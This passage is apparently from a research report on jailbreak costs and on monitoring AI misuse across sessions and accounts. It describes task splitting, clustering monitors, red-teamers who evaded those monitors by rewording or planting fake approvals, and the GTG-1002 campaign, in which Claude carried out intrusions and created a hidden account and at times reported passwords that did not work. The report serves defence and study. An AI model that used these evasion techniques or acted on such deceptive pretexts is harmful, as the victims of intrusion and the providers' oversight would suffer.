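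This largely resolves the contradiction over GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's experts could see why an attack had failed and change it, while FAR.AI's attacks could not change. By the time FAR.AI tested the model, OpenAI had also fixed the jailbreaks it knew about. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $1,050, less than a tenth of the supposed lower bound. The queries for the institute's automated attack of February 2026 cost even less, but the attack took months to develop and targeted older systems.

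### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax, and it was large for some of the disguises that got past Anthropic's paired classifiers. But Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which indicates that the tax disappears as models become more capable.

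Newer tests also found that jailbreaks reduce a model's capability little. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

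The prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard rely on graders that tested whether an answer was specific, relevant and detailed, but not whether it was correct. The graders compared each answer with a list of expected details, which the researchers had extracted from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A confident wrong answer with the right headings could score well. The institute's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours is similarly limited because it measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the information.

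OpenAI's test also shows why a jailbreak is less likely to succeed on an operation with many steps than on a single question. With the safeguards on, the model solved only 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the same jailbreak, and none after OpenAI's fixes. The 0% applies only to this known attack, which OpenAI had just worked to stop. Each task takes hundreds of calls to software tools, so even a rare block can end an attempt. If a task needs 200 calls, blocks occur at random, and any block ends the attempt, blocking just over 1% of calls would cut success from 83% to 10%.

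OpenAI argues on similar grounds that it can worry less about jailbreaks that work for only one request. A serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each needed its own jailbreak, OpenAI says the attacker's cost would grow "exponentially". But if the attacker can keep the steps that worked and reword the one that failed, as with the clicking lock, the cost of each step is added to the total rather than multiplying it. In the example with 200 calls, retrying the blocked ones would add only two or three calls. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if a block has lasting consequences, such as a closed account or lost work.

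### Comparing prices with an attacker's budget

Unlike a success rate, the cost of an attack reflects the skill and money it requires. The International AI Safety Report's figure for prompt injection, about 50% success within ten attempts, doesn't show how much of either went into those attempts. Two systems can have the same success rate even if one can be broken with a sentence copied from a forum and the other takes a month of specialist work. Putting a price on each attack makes the two systems comparable and lets anyone check the price against what a particular attacker could afford.

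The dollar cost of breaking a model is a distorted measure of its security because it rises with the developer's fees. If two models have equally weak safeguards and one charges twice as much per word, the more expensive one looks twice as secure. This effect was probably modest for Grok and Gemini. Gemini's cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's; a factor of 3.5 came from the smaller number of jailbreaks, and the rest came from the higher cost of the search. Hours of expert work aren't affected by fees but depend on the expert, so the best record of a test would report the success rate, time and money together and describe the attacker.

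The leaderboard is useful for ranking both models and domains. Grok and Gemini scored well below Claude and GPT under every setting, and the domains where random attacks succeeded most were also those where expert attacks succeeded most (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models). A developer can therefore find its weakest areas cheaply, without first hiring an expert. The test also exposes safeguards that are too cheap to break. A universal jailbreak that costs under $300 and uses mostly public techniques is within almost anyone's reach, and an attacker who fails against Claude or GPT can switch to a weaker model.

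The strong results are much harder to use. Clymer and colleagues gave their novice up to $30,000, more than twice FAR.AI's lower bound, so FAR.AI's test does not show that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would hold out against even that novice if the novice had the toolkit. More testing could raise the bound, but slowly, because under the rule of three the bound is about a third of the cost of testing the whole list of candidates. Testers would have to spend about $90,000 and still find nothing to raise it above $30,000, or about $30 million to raise it above the budget of a group with $10 million.

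Even then, the bound would apply only to attackers who keep choosing from the same list of static attacks. A determined group would hire someone like the institute's experts, who have so far broken every system they have tested. We can't estimate from these prices how likely such a group would be to fail.

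## How monitoring across sessions and accounts works

Request-level monitoring can miss an operation like the hospital attack when a customer splits it into innocent-looking questions spread over four accounts. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because the model will answer each question and the attacker combines the answers.

### How much splitting a task helps

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of splitting a question into smaller ones. They used questions that weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity. A weak model without safeguards split each question, put the smaller questions to a strong model and worked out an answer from the replies.

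GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers were probably guesses. Splitting had no advantage against models that were easy to jailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered 88.7% correctly under the best jailbreak and 82.0% when the questions were split. Stronger request-level safeguards therefore give attackers more reason to split their tasks.

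In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) asked nine models to help produce a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, varying only how they delivered the task. They counted a run as successful if it yielded at least half of the necessary components. The success rate averaged 18.7% when one message contained the whole task, 26% when they spread it over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when they sent each piece to a fresh conversation. The models differed a lot, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost none of the components with all three methods.

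Davis Brown, who led the 2025 benchmark, then worked with another team on operations spread over several accounts (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). They had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, supervise agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2. The supervisor was given the goal of solving a hacking exercise, and it assigned each agent a small job that looked like ordinary engineering. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard exercises. With the agents it solved about 37%, or 40% when it didn't disguise the jobs, so hiding the purpose reduced its success rate only slightly.

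At modest false-positive rates, a request-level monitor caught this attack about 20% of the time. The same monitor caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation, where it had access to all the pieces. Some earlier work had studied that easier case, including a 2025 paper by Yueh-Han and colleagues on lightweight monitors that follow a conversation step by step.

### One request through the online monitor

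Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that compares each request with earlier ones from every account before deciding whether to allow it. It works in six steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a language model with instructions, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
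3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of related requests, and assigns the request to the nearest one. If none is near enough, it starts a new cluster.
4. It stores the request and its score in the cluster's memory, drops duplicates, and sorts the entries from most to least suspicious.
5. It adds up the highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the total passes a threshold.
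6. If it does, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together with the new request, and allows or refuses the request.

In symbols, step 3 finds the cluster

j* = the *j* for which ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ is largest

where *e* is the embedding of the new request and *cⱼ* the centre of cluster *j*. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a larger total the more alike the lists are. If even the largest total is below a threshold τ (tau), the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster *j\** and shifts the centre slightly towards itself.

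Step 5 also requires a minimum number of entries to each be fairly suspicious, so one alarming request among many innocent ones isn't enough. A request goes straight to step 6 if it scores high by itself but not quite high enough for the system to refuse it outright.

Suppose five accounts each send one small piece of the same attack on a hospital's network. The ordinary monitor blocks anything that scores 0.8 or more, and τ is 0.7. A cluster needs three entries that each score at least 0.4 and together total more than 1.6. These numbers are invented.

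| Account | Suspicion score | Similarity to the nearest cluster | What happens | Sum of the three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.31 | Starts a new cluster | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.88 | Joins it | 0.95 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.84 | Joins it | 1.35 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.91 | Joins it | 1.50 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.86 | Joins it and triggers a review | 1.65 |

A request-level monitor would allow all five requests. With monitoring across sessions and accounts, the fifth request takes the total past 1.6, and a language model reads the related requests together. The model is instructed to treat suspicious steps from several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session. If it recognises the attack, it refuses the fifth request, but the attacker already has the answers to the first four.

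The tests used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for steps 1 and 6, so any improvement came from showing the model more evidence.

### What it costs to check every request

The system has to do all this before the customer gets an answer. Brown and colleagues give the cost of one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

The O means "grows in proportion to". The ordinary monitor's work is O(1) because it doesn't depend on how much traffic there has been. An embedding has *d* entries and there are *M* clusters, so comparing the request with every cluster's centre takes *dM* work, and ranking the clusters by similarity takes *M* log *M*. *C* is the work of the review in step 6, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 if it doesn't.

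Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. Suppose there are a million past conversations in 5,000 clusters, and each embedding has 1,000 entries. Comparing the request with every centre takes 5 million multiplications, while comparing it with every past conversation would take a billion. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch by comparing every pair would take about 10¹⁵.

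As an example of periodic regrouping, Brown and colleagues cite Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024 for studying how people use AI while protecting their privacy. A provider can use such a system to discover a pattern of misuse afterwards, but it is too slow to stop a request before it is answered. In the simulation, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer with the online monitor than with the ordinary one. The long waits fell mainly on the remaining requests, which went to review.

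### How much it catches

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed the conversations from their distributed attacks into recordings of harmless programming and web sessions. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. An operation counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

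| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Operations caught by the online monitor | False positives | Operations caught by the request-level monitor | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The request-level monitor does far better here than its earlier 20%, probably because an operation sends many requests and catching any one of them is now enough. This is encouraging for providers that have only a request-level monitor, provided they act on a single flag and can identify the operation's other accounts.

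The online monitor outperforms the request-level monitor at every setting, catching roughly 10 percentage points more operations at equal false-positive rates. At the looser setting, it catches the same share of operations with half the false positives. The amount of harmless traffic around an attack doesn't affect a request-level monitor's two rates, so its fall from 75% to 55% reflects the stricter setting. The online monitor does perform worse when there is more harmless traffic. It caught up to 87.2% of operations with at most 3.09% false positives when the ratio of harmless to attack traffic was 10 to one, but 85.0% with 4.30% false positives at 100 to one. Large providers have far higher ratios than that, at which false alarms become a separate problem.

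Brown and colleagues also report that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. At the looser setting, the time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a request-level monitor that caught 68.3% of operations. They label this measure TTD₉₉, presumably the 99th percentile, which is the number of steps that only 1% of operations exceed. A missed operation counts at its full length. Both monitors missed far more than 1% of operations, so the two figures probably depend largely on how long the missed operations ran. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how soon the monitor would stop a typical attack.

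Whether 25 steps is early enough depends on the operation. The paper reports that distributed attacks could complete essentially the whole break-in before a request-level monitor flagged them, while attacks split within one conversation were typically still gaining access when they were flagged.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They had far more information than a real attacker would, because a dashboard showed them every request's suspicion score and cluster. They could also wipe the monitor's memory and start again.

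The researchers found that renaming files or rewording a task could change the embedding enough to send related requests to different clusters. In the hospital example, if the requests from D and E had landed in a neighbouring cluster, the totals would have been 1.35 and 1.15, and neither would have triggered a review. The final version therefore gathers evidence from a set of nearby clusters. The researchers also found that ambiguous requests from honest customers stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so they made the system remove duplicates and pass only the most suspicious entries to the reviewing model.

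The red-teamers also attacked the reviewing model directly by planting fake approvals and fake classifier results in their requests, hoping the model would treat them as real when it read the cluster. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). When the deception worked, one entry could affect the verdict on other accounts' requests. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within one conversation. For distributed attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, the paper shows how the flagging rate rose as related activity built up, but gives no overall rate.

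The monitor also helped against jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. People looking for a jailbreak try many variations on the same idea, even after switching accounts. Each attempt may look like a normal code review, but a cluster of a dozen versions looks like someone searching for a gap. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text accumulated in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

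Monitoring across sessions and accounts makes adaptive attacks harder to carry out in a way that request-level filters can't. The failed attempts an attacker learns from also give the monitor evidence of what to look for. Automated searches for jailbreaks, which can send hundreds of thousands of queries, should leave even more evidence, although the exercise did not include one.

Brown and colleagues write that attackers who work very hard to disguise their tasks, or who have strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and complete part of an operation. It is unclear how much of the two months went into attacking the final version rather than earlier versions whose faults the researchers then corrected.

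### Deciding what to remember

A monitor can't give a language model everything a customer has written, so it has to select. The simplest method is to keep only the latest messages. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that a window of under 100 recent queries worked well when half of an attacker's queries were harmful. An attacker could defeat this method by adding enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out of the window.

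They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious queries, however old, and had a language model read them together. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged single queries and 0.86 when it judged users by their 30 stored queries. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on this type of attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Interpreting stored queries therefore seems to require a capable model. Padding with harmless queries still raised false positives considerably for every detector they tried.

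Language models can now read very long texts, so a provider might simply give one the entire log. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this with judging each session separately and with keeping only the 50 messages that a ranking program rated highest. All three methods used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 26 attack scenarios mostly involve someone turning a company's AI agent against the company, for example by making it leak passwords bit by bit, but they pose the same problem of connecting evidence across sessions.

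After the first test, a stronger model rewrote the user's messages in any session that the session-by-session judge had flagged. It had up to six attempts per session to get the messages past the judge, and had to keep details such as file names and web addresses unchanged.

| What the model reads | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on 14 harmless logs that resemble attacks |
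|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The entire log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The model was no better at detecting attacks when it read the full log than when it read one session at a time. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so nothing was cut off. In six scenarios after rewriting, the model recognised an attack when it read a suspicious session alone but missed it in the full log, apparently because most of the other sessions looked like authorised work. But it also detected five attacks in the full log that it missed when it read each session alone.

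The 50-message memory did best, but the rewriting model had practised only against the session-by-session judge. Nobody had tried to find wording that would keep the important messages out of the memory, so the score of 19 out of 26 doesn't reflect an adaptive attack on that design. With only 26 scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from about 54% to 86% for the memory and from about 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz describes the results as directional and warns against using them to rank particular models.

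### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman object to keeping only the most suspicious messages, because a message may look suspicious only after a later one arrives. A copy of a login page looks harmless until the same person asks for an email that links to it. Their detector, Magnet, records what the model has produced for users and ignores what they say they want.

Experts first write a list of the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the answers, without the user's messages, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system then combines the sessions:

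V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Each *v* is one session's row of ones and zeros, and *V*, the user's inventory, has a one wherever any session does. If an attack needs four components and three sessions produced (1,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,0), the inventory is (1,1,1,0), or three out of four. The system flags the user when the inventory includes a chosen share of any attack's components. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory and, in principle, repeated sessions don't either, so padding shouldn't help an attacker.

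Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately, and the other kept the 20 messages closest to known attack components. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most relevant messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

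The large improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. If half the scenarios were attacks, which fits all the published rates, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks and the 20-message detector caught 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that keeping an inventory works better than remembering messages.

A test with repeated messages separates the two designs more clearly, but less neatly than expected in theory. When Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 20 or 25 times, the copies crowded other evidence out of the 20-message memory, and that design's recall fell from 59% to about 43%. With 5 to 15 copies, however, its recall rose to between 64% and 71%. Copies should have had no effect on Magnet, but its recall fell from 73% to between 62% and 70%. Each figure comes from about 100 attacks, so some of these changes are probably noise.

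Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. It also keeps a separate inventory for each user ID, so an attacker who obtains one component on each of four accounts never fills any inventory. The online monitor works across accounts and needs no list of components, but it can link the pieces of an attack only if they are similar enough to share a cluster, and a login page and an email may not be. A provider could try to combine the two methods by keeping an inventory for each cluster, or for each group of accounts that seem to belong together, but neither paper tests this.

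### What happened to similar monitors for image classifiers

Researchers tried monitoring across queries on image classifiers several years before they tried it on chatbots, and adaptive attackers defeated those monitors. To make a classifier mislabel an image, an attacker who can see only its answers usually sends many slightly different versions of the image. In 2019 Chen and colleagues built a detector that stored each account's queries and measured each new image's average distance from the 50 most similar earlier ones. If that distance fell below a threshold, the provider closed the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

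The two attacks Chen and colleagues tested still succeeded every time, but one set off 288 detections on average and the other 6,377, and the attacker would have lost an account with each detection. Both attacks averaged one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needed about 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it was catching the attackers almost as soon as it could. The researchers also tried to evade it by rotating, shifting or brightening the images. Each of these attacks still caused over a hundred detections, and the researchers concluded that the defence remained secure.

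Each new account could make about 50 queries before the 2019 detector could flag it, so once attackers had methods that needed fewer queries, they needed few accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked the detector with success rates of 98% to 100%, always using fewer than 25 accounts. The most efficient attack took 67 queries and two accounts. Some of these attacks were easier than those of 2019 because any wrong label counted as a success, but the detector was clearly no longer a serious obstacle.

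*Blacklight* (2020) had already criticised the 2019 design as weak against a persistent attacker with several accounts. Its detector kept one shared record for all accounts and refused any image too similar to an earlier one. Every standard attack that Feng and colleagues ran against it failed. *Blacklight* estimated that an attacker who waited for the record's daily reset would need about three years.

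Feng and colleagues got past shared-record detectors by using each refusal as a sign that a query was too similar to an earlier one, which let them work out how different the next query had to be. On one set of small images, one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99%, with about 1,500 queries on average. For every combination of shared-record detector and image collection they tested, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. Changing the detector's settings made the attacks longer, but the extra queries would have cost only $1 to $18.

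*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how often such detectors can catch attacks, given the trade-off with false positives. Other researchers have kept trying to improve the detectors, for example in *AdvQDet* (2024).

The online monitor for language models shares the feature that Feng and colleagues exploited, which is that it groups requests by similarity and attackers can learn something about the boundaries from refusals. The red-teamers who renamed files to split their requests between clusters did much the same thing with the help of a dashboard. A real attacker would have to infer the boundaries from refusals, which is slower. Refusals would also be a less direct signal than in the image tests, because a language model must first read the requests and classify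 them as harmful, so similarity alone never leads to a refusal.

Similarity between queries is more useful for catching people who are still searching for a way past the safeguards than for catching an operation whose separate steps the model will answer. Someone attacking an image classifier has to send similar queries, because the attack works by making small changes. The same is true of someone who searches for a jailbreak by trying variations. But a person who splits an intrusion into twenty different jobs doesn't need to make them similar, and the jobs may have only the target in common.

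## Where monitoring across accounts falls short

A monitor that compares requests across accounts can recognise an operation whose individual requests look harmless, as long as those requests resemble one another. Even a monitor that grouped them perfectly would still be limited, because harmful operations are rare, accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people, providers don't keep every record, and an operation can finish before anybody recognises it.

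### Seven true alarms among 14,700

At its stricter setting, the online monitor that Brown and colleagues built caught 65.8% of operations and wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations. Suppose that a provider gets the same rates on a million sessions, ten of them harmful:

True alarms: 10 × 0.658 = about 7

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.0147 = about 14,700

Roughly one alarm in 2,200 is real. The general formula is

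share of alarms that are true = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

where *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and π (pi) the share of sessions that are harmful. When π is this small, better recall hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all ten harmful sessions would still raise 14,700 false alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 7 in a million, over 2,000 times lower than the published rate.

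| False-positive rate | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 14,700 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6% |
| 0.0007% | 7 | About half |

The table assumes that recall stays at 65.8%, although it would probably fall at stricter settings.

The published recall is also measured per operation, not per session, so the figure of seven true alarms is right only if the ten harmful sessions are ten separate operations. If they all belong to one operation, the provider has about a two-in-three chance of catching it. This example has about 100,000 harmless sessions for every harmful one, compared with 100 in the test, and the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The rate of ten in a million is invented, and even the companies know only about the misuse they have found.

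A provider can make the alarms manageable by reviewing them in stages. Suppose a stronger AI model rereads the flagged sessions, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. Human reviewers then get about 147 false alarms and six true ones, which take about 76 hours to review at half an hour each. If a million sessions arrive every day, the provider needs ten reviewers on duty each day, compared with more than 900 without the model's review.

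The assumption that the second stage clears 99% of false alarms may be too optimistic. The first model has already flagged every session that reaches it, and many of these sessions will come from people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security testers whom companies pay to break into their networks. A second model may well flag them wrongly too.

The provider can also filter the traffic before the monitor judges it. If a filter that takes little compute could remove 95% of the harmless sessions without losing any harmful ones, false alarms would fall from 14,700 to about 735. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar search, which covered 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so even a preselected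 group needed careful review.

With so many false alarms, the automatic response to a flag has to be mild. A provider can ask the customer to verify their identity, or make the model more cautious with that account, as OpenAI does with Astra. It can reserve bans for cases that people have confirmed.

### Accounts and the people behind them

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested per-user detectors that rely on a stable identifier for each user, but they acknowledge that attackers may change accounts. The online monitor can group requests from different accounts, but the provider still has to work out which accounts to close.

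Accounts are easy to get in bulk. Google reports that attackers now use automated registration and professional middleware (software that sits between a user and the model) to get anonymous access to premium models. The largest such operation that Anthropic has measured collected a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model (illicit distillation). Anthropic attributes it to Alibaba. One pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Losing 6,600 accounts to bans, the earlier estimate for an automated jailbreak search, would not deter an organisation of this size.

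Many people can also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A monitor that kept a history for this account would have mixed that customer's requests with everyone else's.

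Stolen access causes a different problem because the activity appears under an honest customer's name. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code that works for anyone who copies it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) explains that malware can also steal a session in which the customer has already logged in. The thief then doesn't have to log in, and closing the account punishes the victim.

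Some operations are split across providers, so no single provider can see the whole operation. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks between two models. A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without them did the easy but malicious parts. The combination produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model never had to produce anything harmful, so its provider could have monitored every account perfectly and still found nothing to refuse. If the weaker model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider has a record of the malicious parts.

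Criminals already divide work in a similar way. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with invented characters. Claude wrote the messages for over 4,700 of these characters, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the human staff, and a third model made the pictures. Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

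Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it finds signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. But one criminal group in its report could take over sessions from people who had just passed a genuine identity check. A check also confirms only who opened the account, so it doesn't help if someone else is using a stolen key.

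**Vetted access** goes further by limiting the most dangerous functions to customers the provider has approved. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic now routes risky work common to attackers and defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can continue it. OpenAI planned a similar approach for Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

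Vetting customers greatly reduces the base-rate problem. If approved customers run 20,000 sessions instead of a million, a false-positive rate of 1.47% gives 294 false alarms, and a reviewer can call the customer to ask what they were doing. But students, independent researchers and small organisations may struggle to get approval. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal approved access. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

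**Sharing signals** between providers could help them link the parts of an operation that uses several models. Anthropic told other AI companies what it had learned about the dating apps, but only after its investigation. To stop an operation in progress, providers would have to compare suspicious requests within minutes, which would mean giving competitors information about their customers. Account names and internet addresses are less sensitive, but attackers can change them easily. Sharing also can't reveal what an attacker does with a model on their own computer.

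### What the provider may keep

A monitor can compare a request only with earlier requests that the provider has kept. If a provider deletes records after 30 days and an attacker sends one piece of an operation every two weeks, the monitor never has more than three pieces at once. In the earlier example with five accounts, it needed all five pieces before it ordered a review.

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores none of their conversations. A filter can still check each request while the model handles it, but the provider has nothing to compare later. Encryption can also prevent later searches if only the customer can decrypt the stored conversations.

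In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a request that its biology classifier had blocked, which sought help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform normally sent the scientists' requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Its developers were less careful and did their own programming through ordinary resellers and false accounts, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about them.

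Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines. A monitor with complete records would have made the investigation easier, but someone would still have had to decide whether the research was acceptable.

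Providers have good reasons to keep less data. People discuss illnesses, legal disputes and unreleased products with these models, and hospitals and law firms may have a duty to keep such information confidential. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. Conversations can also be passed to other companies. According to Anthropic's report, several Chinese AI developers sent their own customers' conversations to Claude to collect training data, apparently without telling the customers. The conversations included names, email addresses, company data and working passwords.

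False alarms further reduce privacy, because each one may lead a stranger to read an innocent person's conversation. A system that links everything a person has asked under several names would also be useful for political surveillance. Some customers Anthropic banned were building tools to identify and monitor dissidents.

A provider could delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep flagged ones longer, and make data retention mandatory only for customers who want its most dangerous functions. Anthropic argues that for advanced biology, providers need some retained data as well as information about the customer and their institution. That seems proportionate where a few answers could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would be much harder to justify for a law firm that wants help with contracts.

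### Operations that finish in hours

AI agents have shortened some attacks so much that human reviewers can't respond in time. Anthropic's report describes several attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. In one, the attackers went from first access to large-scale theft at a software company within hours. In another, they started with one stolen developer credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened either case the next morning would have been too late to prevent the theft or the takeover.

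An automatic monitor has a better chance against a fast attack because detection depends more on the number of steps than on the number of hours. In Brown and colleagues' test, detection took about 25 harmful steps on their chosen measure. An agent taking two steps a second would reach that point in about 13 seconds. Such speed is also suspicious, although honest companies run fast agents too. Slow operations give reviewers more time, but they may last longer than the provider keeps its records.

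The best response to a fast operation is probably to let the monitor pause it automatically and have a person decide afterwards whether it may continue. False alarms then become a problem again, since pausing every flagged session would interrupt 14,700 harmless ones in the example. An interruption could be serious for a company that is using the model to fight off an intruder. A provider could limit the harm by pausing only certain actions, such as running commands on outside networks, and letting the rest of the session continue.

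### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that tested most of these limits at once. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

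The attackers had built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses, testing whether a password worked, or extracting data. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The program tracked the whole operation and combined the results. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude had no way to check this claim, which many customers could make truthfully.

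Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

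The group's deception worked for a while, but Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. The report does not identify which system raised the alarm or when the campaign began, so readers cannot calculate how long detection took.

Anthropic then took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed open for part of that time. It also warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

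By then the attackers had broken into a handful of the targets. They had stolen passwords, moved from one internal system to others, and searched stolen data for valuable intelligence. In the database example, Claude also created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and closing the Claude accounts could not remove those teams from the victims' networks.

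The detection still had some value. Most of the roughly 30 targets do not appear among the confirmed intrusions, though Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts had already failed and how many it interrupted. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

After the attack, Anthropic was still working on monitoring for attacks of this type. It improved its cybersecurity classifiers, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and started developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations.

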